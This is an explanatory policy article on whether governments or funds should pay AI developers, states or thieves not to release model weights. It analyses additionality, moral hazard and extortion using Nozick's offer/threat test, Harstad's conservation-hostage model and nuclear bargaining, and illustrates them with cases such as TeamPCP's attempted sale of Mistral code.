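# Paying actors not to release AI model weights: moral hazard and extortion risk

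## What does it mean to pay for not releasing weights, and what could go wrong?

A restraint payment is money or another benefit that one party gives another in return for not doing something harmful. The best-known cases come from nuclear diplomacy. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under a 1994 agreement that promised it fuel oil and two power reactors. Similarly, a government, coalition or dedicated fund that wants to prevent the publication of a dangerous AI model could pay the company or state that has the model to keep it private. The payer would hope to prevent a harm much larger than the payment. But the recipient and others watching might conclude that the power to publish something dangerous is worth money, and act on that.

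### Weights and open release

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. Producing them takes a long and expensive training run, but copying them is as easy as copying any other large file. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new data. Open release means publishing the weights so that anyone can download them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses the term "open-weight" rather than "open-source" because a developer can publish the weights while keeping its training data and code secret. The usual alternative to open release is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let customers send queries through an application programming interface (API). The developer can then filter requests and cut off users who misbehave.

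Nobody can undo an open release. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, observe that a developer who later finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it, and that malicious users have good reason to keep the old one. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, taking the file down slows its spread but does not retrieve existing copies. Safeguards inside the model offer limited protection. The institute reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove protections added by fine-tuning. In its joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, removing dangerous material from the training data was more than ten times better at resisting malicious fine-tuning, but a developer has to decide to do this before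 training the model.

Whoever has the weights and could release them (the holder) still has the file after being paid, and can easily release it later. The payer needs assurance, a believable promise that the danger ends once it has paid, but this is hard to give for something that fits on a disk.

### The weakest link

One published copy of a model's weights can serve the whole world, so how well restraint protects people depends on the least restrained holder. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. The classic illustration, which *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* credits to Hirshleifer (1983), is an island whose inhabitants build dykes against flooding. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, however high the others are. Özcan and colleagues note that one AI company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open.

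*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to think about how much it helps to pay one holder not to release weights. It gives a yearly rate to each route by which someone might obtain a capability, such as theft, independent development or a competitor's release. If the routes are independent, the rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by their sum.

Suppose, hypothetically, that five developers hold equivalent models and each would release its weights at a rate of 0.2 a year, which means an average wait of five years. Together the rates sum to 1, so the first release comes after one year on average. Paying one developer to withhold its weights lowers the sum to 0.8 and lengthens the average wait to fifteen months. Paying four lengthens it to five years, and only paying all five prevents a release. This calculation assumes that paying one developer doesn't change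 the others' plans, which someone worried about copycat threats would dispute.

Delay can still be worth having, but its value depends on who is delayed. In Commey's main scenario, well-resourced adversaries find a substitute for a withheld model after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after about 1.43 years, so withholding holds defenders back for longer. It does more to hinder opportunists with no other route to the capability, who would get nearly all of it from an open release. These rates are assumptions, not measurements, and each of the four release policies in Commey's model comes out best under some set of them. For hacking skills, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an observed gap, with open models trailing closed ones by four to seven months in an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute. If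 that gap persists, paying only the developer of a leading closed model would buy a delay of months.

### Is there anything here worth paying to prevent?

Much of the technology industry supports releasing weights. On 24 July 2026, 32 companies and industry organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a joint statement, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Google joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic had not signed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights let organisations control their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid dependence on a single provider, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They also argue that open weights strengthen competition and give defenders tools comparable to those that attackers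 already use. They concede "real and distinct risks", including that a developer loses control of its weights on release. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds that users can truly own an AI only if its weights are open, because otherwise they use it on a company's terms.

Others doubt that withholding a model's weights contains its capabilities. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to a few organisations. Within weeks, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same code from older open models working in parallel. If that is typical, paying a developer to withhold one model's weights would not stop others from getting similar capabilities.

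Someone can also accept that a release would kill people and still not want to stop it. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 expected deaths a year, mostly from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. It still judges such releases probably beneficial on balance, because open models help outside researchers work on AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do, both of which reduce the risk of a later AI takeover. It reaches the opposite conclusion for more capable models, such as those that could speed up AI research by half. These conclusions rest on one writer's estimates, which the essay calls quite uncertain, and one commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models then available.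 Seger and colleagues argue that the risks of opening some highly capable models may outweigh the benefits, and that staged release or supervised access for researchers can provide some of the benefits at less risk.

Paying an actor not to release a model's weights therefore makes sense only if the payer has already concluded that releasing them would do more harm than good and that nobody else is about to release an equivalent model.

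### What a payer could offer, and to whom

Cash is the simplest form of payment, and the hardest to recover if the holder publishes the weights anyway. Chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, would suit a holder short of computing power, but would also help it train its next model. The payer could instead arrange API access to a stronger closed model, and could cut off that access if the weights were published. A government could also suspend sanctions, possibly with a snapback, which restores them automatically if the holder breaks the deal.

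The holder of the weights might be the developer that trained the model and hopes to gain customers or influence by publishing it. It might also be a state that uses the model as an instrument of policy, or a thief who copied the weights and whose promises no court will enforce.

### Three failures

A restraint payment can go wrong in three ways that people often run together.

A fund can end up paying for restraint that would have happened anyway. If a company makes its money by selling access to a closed model and has never considered publishing the weights, a fund that pays it to keep them private gets nothing in return. The payment lacks additionality, meaning it does not change what the recipient does. This can happen without anyone behaving badly, and even if the company never asked for payment.

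Moral hazard arises when someone behaves worse because a payment or protection makes it profitable. For example, a developer might plan to remove virology papers from its training data, then learn that a fund pays developers not to release dangerous models. A model trained without the papers would earn nothing from the fund, so the developer leaves them in. Even if the developer threatens no one and honours the agreement after taking the money, there is one more dangerous model whose weights could be stolen.

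Extortion means demanding payment by threatening a harm that one would not otherwise cause. The company with the closed model would be committing extortion if it told a government that it would publish the weights next month unless the government paid. Publishing would ruin the company's business, so the demand works only if the threat is credible, meaning the government believes the company would carry it out if refused.

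The same company can go through these failures in sequence. It might receive a payment it never asked for, notice that the fund pays more to developers who seem tempted to release their weights, and then start hinting that it might release its own.

### Compensation and extortion

Paying a developer not to release weights can work. Suppose a developer really intends to publish them and expects $40 million in new business as a result. That sum is its opportunity cost, the amount it gives up by not releasing. A $40 million payment would compensate the developer for this loss. If the payer hands over $100 million, the extra $60 million is rent, the part of a payment above the opportunity cost. An extortionist preferred to keep the weights private from the start, so it gives up nothing by doing so, and everything it receives is rent.

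A high price alone does not prove extortion, however. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, a passer-by demands an exorbitant fee to rescue a drowning person, though the rescue would be easy. If the passer-by has no duty to help, the demand may be neither a threat nor coercion. It is still ugly, and philosophers usually call it exploitation. A developer that would have released the weights anyway and asks for a billion dollars not to is in a similar position.

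Demanding money not to publish model weights can be wrong even if publishing them would be lawful. *Coercion*, an encyclopedia entry by Kiener, discusses the similar case of blackmail, in which a person may be fully entitled to report a crime to the police but still does wrong by threatening to report it unless the criminal complies with some unrelated demand.

### Offer or threat: Nozick's test

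The philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" provides the standard way to tell an offer from a threat. An offer makes the recipient better off than they would be in the normal course of events, called the baseline, and a threat makes them worse off.

The test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, involves splitting a proposal into its two halves and comparing the half the recipient likes less with the baseline. A robber says he will harm a passer-by if she keeps her valuables and spare her if she hands them over. People who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent tells a customer that she gets no holiday unless she pays. This is an offer, because people who don't pay for holidays normally get none.

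When a holder of model weights asks to be paid not to release them, the part of the proposal that the payer dislikes is "if you do not pay, I publish". This is an offer if the holder was going to publish anyway, because refusing leaves the payer where it would have been. If the holder was going to keep the weights private, it is a threat, because refusing leaves the payer worse off. The same words can be either, depending on what the holder would have done had no payment been on offer. The rest of this discussion calls that the "baseline".

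Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "expected" can mean either what one predicts or what one is entitled to. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one that the recipient of the proposal prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

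### Three hard cases

A lab that has always published its weights would, judging by its record, publish the next model too, so its proposal to refrain for a fee looks like an offer. But that record may consist entirely of models too weak to do much damage, in which case it is a poor guide to what the lab would do with its first dangerous one. The moral baseline is no clearer. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the current standard, holds that a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, typically by violating a right. Anyone who thinks that publishing a bioweapons assistant violates the rights of its likely victims will therefore call the lab's proposal a threat, whatever the lab has done before. The signatories of the industry statement would probably not accept that publishing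 violates those rights.

The philosopher Michael Gorr thinks the recipient's preferences always determine whether a proposal is coercive. He accepts that if a neighbour disapproves of a man watching television, the man coerces the neighbour by offering to stop for a fee. By that standard, the lab is coercing any payer that dislikes open release. The encyclopedia objects that, by the same standard, an electricity company would be coercing customers when it cuts them off for not paying.

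Harry Frankfurt offered a different baseline, described in the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026), which is what would have happened had the proposer never intervened at all. By this test, a shopkeeper who raises prices isn't threatening customers, because they are worse off than last week but no worse off than if there were no shop. For the lab, the answer depends on what counts as intervening. Its proposal is an offer if we remove only the proposal, since the weights would then be released as usual, but a threat if we remove the lab itself, since there would then be no model to fear.

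The second case is a lab that announces a release shortly after hearing that a fund exists. Nozick's distinction between threats and warnings helps here. A companion handout, also titled *Coercion* (2026), discusses his example of an employer who tells workers that the firm will close if they vote for a union. The statement is a threat if the employer wants to stay open and commits to closing only to sway the vote, and a warning if the employer would close anyway and says so only to inform the workers. The handout marks a third version as disputed, in which the employer would close anyway but makes the announcement to influence the workers.

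A lab that tells the fund it plans to release a model's weights may have invented the plan to get money. It may also have planned the release for a year and told the fund as a courtesy, or planned it and mentioned it only because there was now something to gain. The timing looks suspicious in all three cases, and an honest lab has the same reason as a dishonest one to speak before the fund has spent its budget.

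The third case is a state that says withholding weights would weaken its sovereignty. This claim has some merit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing off open models, without other measures, deepens poorer countries' dependence on infrastructure that others control. Foreign closed models can also suddenly become unavailable. The R Street Institute describes how a US Commerce Department order in June 2026 took two Anthropic models offline worldwide for 18 days. So a state that agrees not to publish its own model may be giving up something real. But sovereignty has no market price, only the state can say how much it values it, and the state has a strong incentive to overstate the amount. The payer therefore can't tell how much of the payment is compensation and how much is rent.

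The state may also accuse the payer of coercion in return. The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that an offer can be coercive when the person making it also keeps the other party from something better. His example is an employer who offers starvation wages to people on an island while preventing them from building boats to leave. If a government has blocked chip exports to a country and then offers it chips for keeping a model private, that country might see the government as much like the employer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that any coercion here comes from the blocking, not the offer, but this reply is unlikely to satisfy a state negotiating over its model.

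### What the payer can see

A payer can rarely observe the baseline that philosophers stipulate in their examples, which is what the holder would do without payment. It can look at the holder's past releases, its published policies and any internal documents it chooses to show, but much of this may date from after the holder learned that money was available. Paying removes the chance to find out, because a holder that takes the money and withholds the weights looks the same whether it had planned to release them, had never planned to, or was bluffing. Refusing to pay is only somewhat more informative. If the weights then appear, the holder may have intended to release them all along, or it may have released them so that the next payer believes its threats.

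## Who could make such a threat today, and has anyone done so?

A threat to publish a model's weights has little force if people can already download an equally capable model. How much a claimant could demand therefore depends partly on how far its model is ahead of the best open one.

The four-to-seven-month gap in hacking skills comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It matches open models with closed ones of similar ability and counts the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second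 comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

The gap could widen again. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and the institute warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat them. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 other tasks, the models had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack.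 K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 tasks on average. The assessment does not convert these scores into a gap in months, and AISI's July figure seems to be the latest estimate in that form.

The most dangerous weights to publish are therefore those of the newest closed models, whose developers have strong commercial reasons to keep them private.

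### Developers that publish their models

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Any of these companies could ask for money to keep its next model private, and could often say truthfully that it would lose something by doing so.

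*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes what Chinese companies gain from publishing model weights. A product director at Z.ai told an interviewer that a company can become famous by publishing its models and still earn money from its API, and that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market. Publishing also helps offset a shortage of computing power, because developers around the world improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to run them.

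Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the licence as custom. Four days before the upload, AISI and CAISI published their assessment of the model. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. There is no sign that any government offered Moonshot anything to hold the weights back.

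A payer would find Alibaba harder to judge. It has published most of its Qwen models but kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sold access to it. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a disagreement inside the company in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. A fund that paid Alibaba to keep such a model private might be paying for what Alibaba's managers already wanted. Yet Alibaba could truthfully say that some of its staff wanted to publish, and even its executives may not know what they would have done without the money.

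Western developers of open models have less to threaten with while Chinese open models are ahead. The French company Mistral was still publishing models in late October 2026, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). Publishing is a normal part of Mistral's business, so a request for money to stop would look more like an offer than a threat. Meta might make a similar case, since it signed the July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights.

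But that letter is a poor guide to what its signatories would do with a dangerous model. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* has grown from 32 signatories to more than 250, now including OpenAI, whose leading models are closed. Anthropic still has not signed. A company can sign a statement in favour of open weights without intending to publish its own best model, so its signature would not show that a later demand for payment was compensation for a cancelled release. The letter asks governments for other support, including access to computing power for startups and researchers and investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

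Hedlin goes further and proposes that the US government pay developers to publish their model weights. The government would set criteria for performance and safety and commit tens of billions of dollars to American labs whose open models met them. A lab that could qualify would give up this money by keeping its model private, so a separate fund paying labs not to release their models might have to outbid the government's programme.

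### Governments with power over their labs

A deal with the Chinese government could cover all Chinese companies, whereas a deal with one company would leave the others free to publish. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government can certainly stop its companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. Webster infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. The US government is less able to make such promises. Cheung and Wang found that, as of August 2026, it had no legal tool for controlling published weights.

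Cheung and Wang also report growing support in China for controls that depend on how advanced a model is. Under a proposal by Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, developers could publish basic technology after a regulatory filing, but frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.

Rules like these would give officials a decision to make about each frontier model, which they could delay or attach conditions to. The rules themselves would not offer restraint in exchange for concessions, but a government that wanted to bargain could tell Washington that a powerful open model was awaiting approval and that its decision might depend on American chip controls. It could do this only with models whose weights had not yet been released.

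Beijing also has reasons both to publish and to withhold models, which affect what a payer would be buying. Cheung and Wang describe open models as part of a national strategy to reduce the effect of American chip controls, support Chinese chipmakers and spread Chinese technical standards in poorer countries. Beijing would lose some of these benefits by withholding models that serve the strategy, so it would presumably want a great deal in return.

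The most dangerous models could face stricter rules. Under Chen's proposal, developers in principle could not publish core technology that affects national security, or could do so only in a limited way. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, including any that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Neither proposal is law, though Cheung and Wang note that the commerce ministry has already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. If China adopted such a list, a foreign payer would gain nothing by paying for restraint that the law already required. A Chinese demand for payment would then be a threat by Nozick's test, since refusing would leave the payer worse off than if Beijing had applied its own rules.

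There appears to be no public case of a government or AI developer offering to withhold a model's weights in return for money or concessions, or threatening to publish them if refused. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because both sides would have reasons to keep such talks private. For now, the worry that labs or governments might do this rests on theory and on analogies with other threats, such as nuclear programmes.

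### Insiders and thieves

An employee with access to a model's weights could copy them and demand money from the company or a government. Leading labs do lose control of files, sometimes by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Days earlier, the company had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model. A tool's source code is much less dangerous than a model's weights, but the incidents show that a developer that promises to keep something private also needs the security to do so.

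Someone who claims to have stolen files may have nothing. In November 2026, a ransomware gang called The Gentlemen listed Nvidia on its extortion site with a ten-day countdown to a leak but provided no stolen files or technical evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Faces Hack Claim From the Gentlemen Ransomware Gang* (2026). A thief who had a model's weights could prove it by sending the developer a small part of the file. A payer that did not insist on proof would invite demands from people who had stolen nothing.

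### The sale of Mistral's code

The closest real case to a threat to release weights involves TeamPCP, a criminal group that hid malicious code in widely used free software. The code stole login credentials from developers who installed the software, and the group used them to infect more tools. In May 2026 the attack reached Mistral. Mistral (2026) said in a security advisory that the attack involved one developer's device and led to the publication of infected versions of its software packages, but did not affect its wider infrastructure.

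Within days, an account using TeamPCP's name offered about 450 of Mistral's internal code repositories for $25,000. The price was negotiable, and the group promised to sell to only one buyer. It invited Mistral to be that buyer and said it would publish everything for free if nobody bought the files within a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The group said it would destroy the files if Mistral paid, according to PixelMind AI's *TeamPCP Hackers Put 450 Mistral AI Repos and 5GB of Source Code*.

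The group described the files as code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* found that the repository names looked plausible, but the post included no samples or technical proof. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had got into a code management system. It said the affected data was not part of its core repositories, and that the attackers had not reached its hosted services, user data or research environments. An OECD incident entry, *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach*, adds that the group took training data, but an AI system wrote the entry, and neither the sale listing nor Mistral's statement supports the claim.

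Neither the listing nor Mistral's statement mentions model weights. The archive is also very unlikely to have contained a large model. At two bytes per weight, a common format, 5 gigabytes would hold 2.5 billion weights even if the archive contained no code, and leading models have many times more. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, so a thief could hardly demand money to keep those private.

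TeamPCP's offer was partly an auction and partly extortion. If another criminal would have paid $25,000 for the files, the group would have given up that sum by destroying them, and Mistral would have had to match it. If nobody else wanted the files, the group would have given up almost nothing, so nearly all of any payment from Mistral would have been rent.

Public reports do not establish whether anyone paid, or whether the group carried out its threat that month. By 20 May, Hackread reported, the group was asking $95,000 for 3,800 internal repositories stolen from the software platform GitHub. Australian police arrested two alleged members on 26 August and charged them with a combined 14 offences (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*).

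Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) reports a Google researcher's estimate that TeamPCP had made only a few tens of thousands of dollars from extortion. Its victims had spent several hundred million dollars on repairs. To earn more, the group had given other criminals access to its stolen data in return for a share of any ransoms. One partner, ShinyHunters, ran its own extortion campaigns and kept the proceeds. Investigators also found backups of stolen data in online storage linked to one suspect. Even if TeamPCP had sincerely promised to destroy its files, some copies might have survived.

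On 17 September, three weeks after the arrests, someone again advertised Mistral source code on a criminal forum. Mistral denied that anyone had broken into its systems, according to *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026). *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that the code closely resembled the material from May. If it was the same code, at least one copy had survived the original sale and the arrests.

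## When is a threat to release believable, and how much could it extract?

There is no real bargain over unreleased weights to study, so any estimate of what a threat could extract has to come from theory. Economists have studied similar standoffs over forests and hostages, and political scientists have studied governments that used the prospect of a nuclear bomb to bargain. Some of their assumptions fail for a file that anyone can copy, but their calculations are a useful starting point.

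### What restraint is worth

In an invented example used throughout, a developer would gain $200 million by publishing a model's weights, and a government expects the release to cost it $2 billion. Any price between those amounts leaves both better off than a release would. If they split the difference evenly, the government pays $1.1 billion, of which $200 million covers the developer's opportunity cost and $900 million is rent.

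An even split assumes that both sides bargain equally well. A developer that could commit itself in advance might get much more than half. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies a seller who designs an auction when a sale to one buyer would harm the others. Such a seller can collect money even from buyers who don't win the item. If the harm is large enough, the seller does best by taking payment from the buyers to sell to nobody.

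By the same logic, a developer that could bind itself to publish unless paid could make a take-it-or-leave-it demand for nearly the whole $2 billion. If the harm fell on five governments, at $400 million each, it could charge each of them nearly that amount and publish if any refused. The ceiling is therefore $2 billion, but few developers could convince five governments that such a commitment was binding.

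The ceiling is lower if someone else might publish an equivalent model anyway. If the probability of that is q, the government's payment prevents harm only in the remaining cases, so restraint is worth (1 − q) × $2 billion.

| Chance of an equivalent release (q) | Value of restraint to the government | Price at an even split | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 billion | $1.1 billion | $900 million |
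| 0.5 | $1 billion | $600 million | $400 million |
| 0.75 | $500 million | $350 million | $150 million |
| 0.9 | $200 million | $200 million | none |

Above 0.9, no price suits both sides. Competition between developers therefore protects governments from extortion, though only by making the harm itself more likely.

The value of q depends on how far ahead the government looks. In the earlier example of five developers, paying one leaves four, which release weights at a combined rate of 0.8 a year. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 55% within a year and 91% within three. A government that needs a year to patch its systems could sensibly pay up to about $900 million, while one that needs three years should pay nothing.

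How much a threat could extract also depends on whom the government fears. At the rates Commey assumes, a well-resourced adversary has about a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after a year, so withholding the weights keeps only that fraction of the new capability from it. Some people would lack the hardware to use the weights even if they had them. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for running its Kimi K3.

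The table holds the developer's gain constant at $200 million. If a rival's release would wipe out that gain too, both sums shrink and some rent remains. At q = 0.9, the split price would be $110 million, of which $90 million is rent. A developer that publishes mainly to be first could therefore extort a little more than the table suggests.

### Why a payer delays

These prices assume that the two sides reach a deal. Harstad (2013), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, asks why such deals so often fail, since rich countries value rainforests highly but pay little to protect them. Someone who pays to conserve a forest already has what they want as long as the owner leaves the trees standing, whereas a car buyer wants to have the car. Harstad calls something like the forest a conservation good, and other examples include hostages, works of art and ruins. Unreleased weights are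 similar, since the government only wants them to stay where they are.

In each round of Harstad's model, the buyer decides whether to buy the forest and, if it doesn't, the owner decides whether to cut. The game ends when the buyer buys or the owner cuts. If the buyer is certain to pay next round, the owner leaves the trees standing and waits, so the buyer has no need to pay. If the buyer never pays, the owner cuts, and a buyer who expects this will hurry to pay first. Neither plan is stable, at least when the price is high enough that the owner would rather sell next round than cut now.

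If the buyer and the owner care only about whether the forest is still there, the only remaining outcome is one in which both act unpredictably. The buyer pays just often enough to make the owner indifferent between cutting and waiting, and the owner cuts just often enough to make the buyer indifferent between paying and waiting. The owner therefore sometimes cuts forest even though both sides would gain from a sale.

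Harstad gives formulas for how fast each side acts. Let C be the owner's gain from cutting, E the buyer's loss, P the price and r the interest rate. If guarding the forest costs the buyer nothing, the buyer pays at a yearly rate of r × C/(P − C) and the owner cuts at a yearly rate of r × P/(E − P). With the invented numbers and interest at 10%, the formulas give the following results.

| Harm from release | Price | Payment rate per year | Release rate per year | Chance that payment comes first |
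|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $300 million | 20% | 1.8% | 92% |
| $2 billion | $1.1 billion | 2.2% | 12.2% | 15% |
| $4 billion | $2.1 billion | 1.1% | 11.1% | 9% |

At the even-split price of $1.1 billion, the developer ends up publishing in 85% of cases. Payment is so rare that the developer expects to gain only $200 million, which it could have had by publishing on the first day. The government expects to lose $1.1 billion, as much as if it had paid immediately. The $900 million difference is lost through delay and release. At a price of $300 million, the developer would expect the same $200 million and the government would expect to lose only $300 million, so the higher price hurts the government without benefiting the developer. In an earlier version with the same title, Harstad (2011) lets the seller name the price, and if both sides are patient, the forest is certain to disappear.

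In one of Harstad's real cases, villagers in the Solomon Islands agreed to protect bottlenose dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars from the Earth Island Institute, a conservation group. After receiving little of the money, the villagers killed as many as 900 dolphins.

### More harm, more payers

In Harstad's model, when the price is negotiated, greater potential harm makes the buyer less likely to pay before a release. The price rises with the harm, and a higher price makes the buyer slower to pay. In the table, the chance that payment comes first falls from 15% to 9% when the harm doubles to $4 billion. If the price stays fixed, greater harm makes payment before a release more likely, because a smaller risk of release is enough to make the buyer pay.

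Additional buyers raise the risk of release because each hopes that another will pay. If five governments would each lose $2 billion from a release and the price is $1.1 billion, their combined payment rate stays at 2.2% a year, but the release rate rises from 12.2% to 14.4%. Harstad finds this arrangement unstable. It tends to shift to one in which a single government might pay and the other four leave it to do so. A coalition that negotiates as a single payer would avoid the problem.

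Harstad's results also bear on the developer that leaves virology papers in its training data because a fund pays for dangerous models. With an even split, the developer gains from doing this, since each extra dollar of harm adds fifty cents to the price. In Harstad's model it doesn't gain, because a higher price only makes payment rarer. The owner gains instead by making cutting more profitable, which forces the buyer to pay more often. A developer would therefore do better to line up customers for an open release than to make its model more dangerous. But a fund that pays promptly would remove the delay, and the developer would again gain from making its model more dangerous.

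### Renting restraint

Harstad's buyer can also lease conservation, paying the owner to leave the forest alone for a fixed period. When the lease ends, the standoff begins again, and the owner eventually cuts. A purchase avoids this, but the buyer then has to guard the forest against loggers or a government that wants it back. Leasing is therefore better when guarding is expensive for the buyer, the owner would gain a lot from cutting, and the buyer would lose fairly little from it. Harstad uses this to explain why countries buy forests for national parks at home but rent conservation abroad.

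With the invented numbers and an even split, a one-year lease is better than a purchase only if guarding would cost the buyer more than about $1.5 billion over time. For a five-year lease, the threshold is about $780 million.

To buy a model's weights outright, the government would need the developer to surrender every copy, and it has no way to check that the developer has done so. The cost of guarding the purchase is effectively unlimited, so every payment for withheld weights is a kind of lease, even if the contract is written as a sale.

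The timing of the government's payments then matters. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, analyse a threat that can be carried out only once, when neither side can commit to keeping a promise. If carrying out the threat would be profitable, a single payment fails because the threatener takes the money and acts anyway. An open-ended series of payments can succeed because the threatener would lose the next payment by acting. If both sides know which payment is the last, the victim won't make it, because the threatener would have no reason to hold back afterwards. The payment before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier payment.

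The prospect of rivals releasing equivalent models shortens the time the developer can expect to be paid, which raises the annual payment it needs to withhold the weights. If no rival were ever going to catch up, $20 million a year at 10% interest would match the developer's $200 million gain from publishing. If rivals release equivalents at a rate of 0.8 a year, the developer expects the payments to stop in little more than a year and needs $180 million a year. Uncertainty about the exact end date helps sustain the arrangement. If a competitor announced its release date in advance, the whole series of payments could unravel unless a contract bound the payer to complete it.

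### How far weights resemble a forest

Publishing weights is even harder to reverse than felling trees, which can sometimes grow back. Harstad's other assumptions fit less well.

The delay arises only because the buyer can choose not to negotiate. Harstad calls this assumption "both strong and crucial", since two sides forced to talk would agree at once. A government will find a public launch date harder to ignore than a developer's letter. If the developer will certainly publish on Friday, the government has one chance to pay and takes it. Harstad considers outcomes with such deadlines and sets them aside, because when the deadline arrives both sides would rather move it than let it pass. A launch date is convincing only if the developer can't easily postpone it, for example because customers have already planned around it.

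The size of the rent depends on what happens if talks fail. Harstad assumes that the owner then cuts. If failed talks instead leave the owner no more likely to cut than before, the price drops to the owner's gain from cutting, and the buyer pays immediately. In the running example, that price is $200 million, which includes no rent. So a government has no reason to offer more than compensation if it expects the developer to return to its old plans when talks fail.

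The model also assumes that both sides know each other's gains and losses and that neither has a reputation to protect. A real government would have to guess the developer's $200 million figure.

Paying is also harder when several developers hold weights, because the government needs every one of them to refrain, which makes this a weakest-link problem. Harstad considers forests that matter independently, and forests of which the buyer needs just one, in which case all but one of the owners cut immediately. Harstad leaves cases where the buyer needs all of them to future research. After the government has paid four of five developers, the fifth can bargain as if it were the only one. At $1.1 billion each, the government would spend $5.5 billion to prevent $2 billion of harm. If it foresees this, it won't pay even the first.

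### Enough capability to threaten, too much to promise

A threat also has to come with a believable promise not to carry it out if the demand is met. In *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe (2015) studied countries that used their ability to make nuclear weapons to bargain with the United States. The closer a country gets to a bomb, the more believable its threat to build one, but the harder it is to convince anyone that it will stop if the United States agrees to its terms. Volpe argues that a country bargains best when it has just learned to enrich uranium or extract plutonium but can't yet quickly make enough for a bomb.

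A country that bargains earlier has little to offer in exchange. In 1975 South Korea tried to use contracts for a French reactor and reprocessing plant as leverage. Washington threatened to end its entire security relationship with South Korea, and Seoul cancelled the plant.

If a country waits too long, the other side demands deeper cuts and more intrusive inspections, because it would have less time to react to cheating. The programme also becomes harder to give up, because the country has already paid the large start-up costs, its engineers have learned from their mistakes, and scientists, officers and politicians have built careers on the project.

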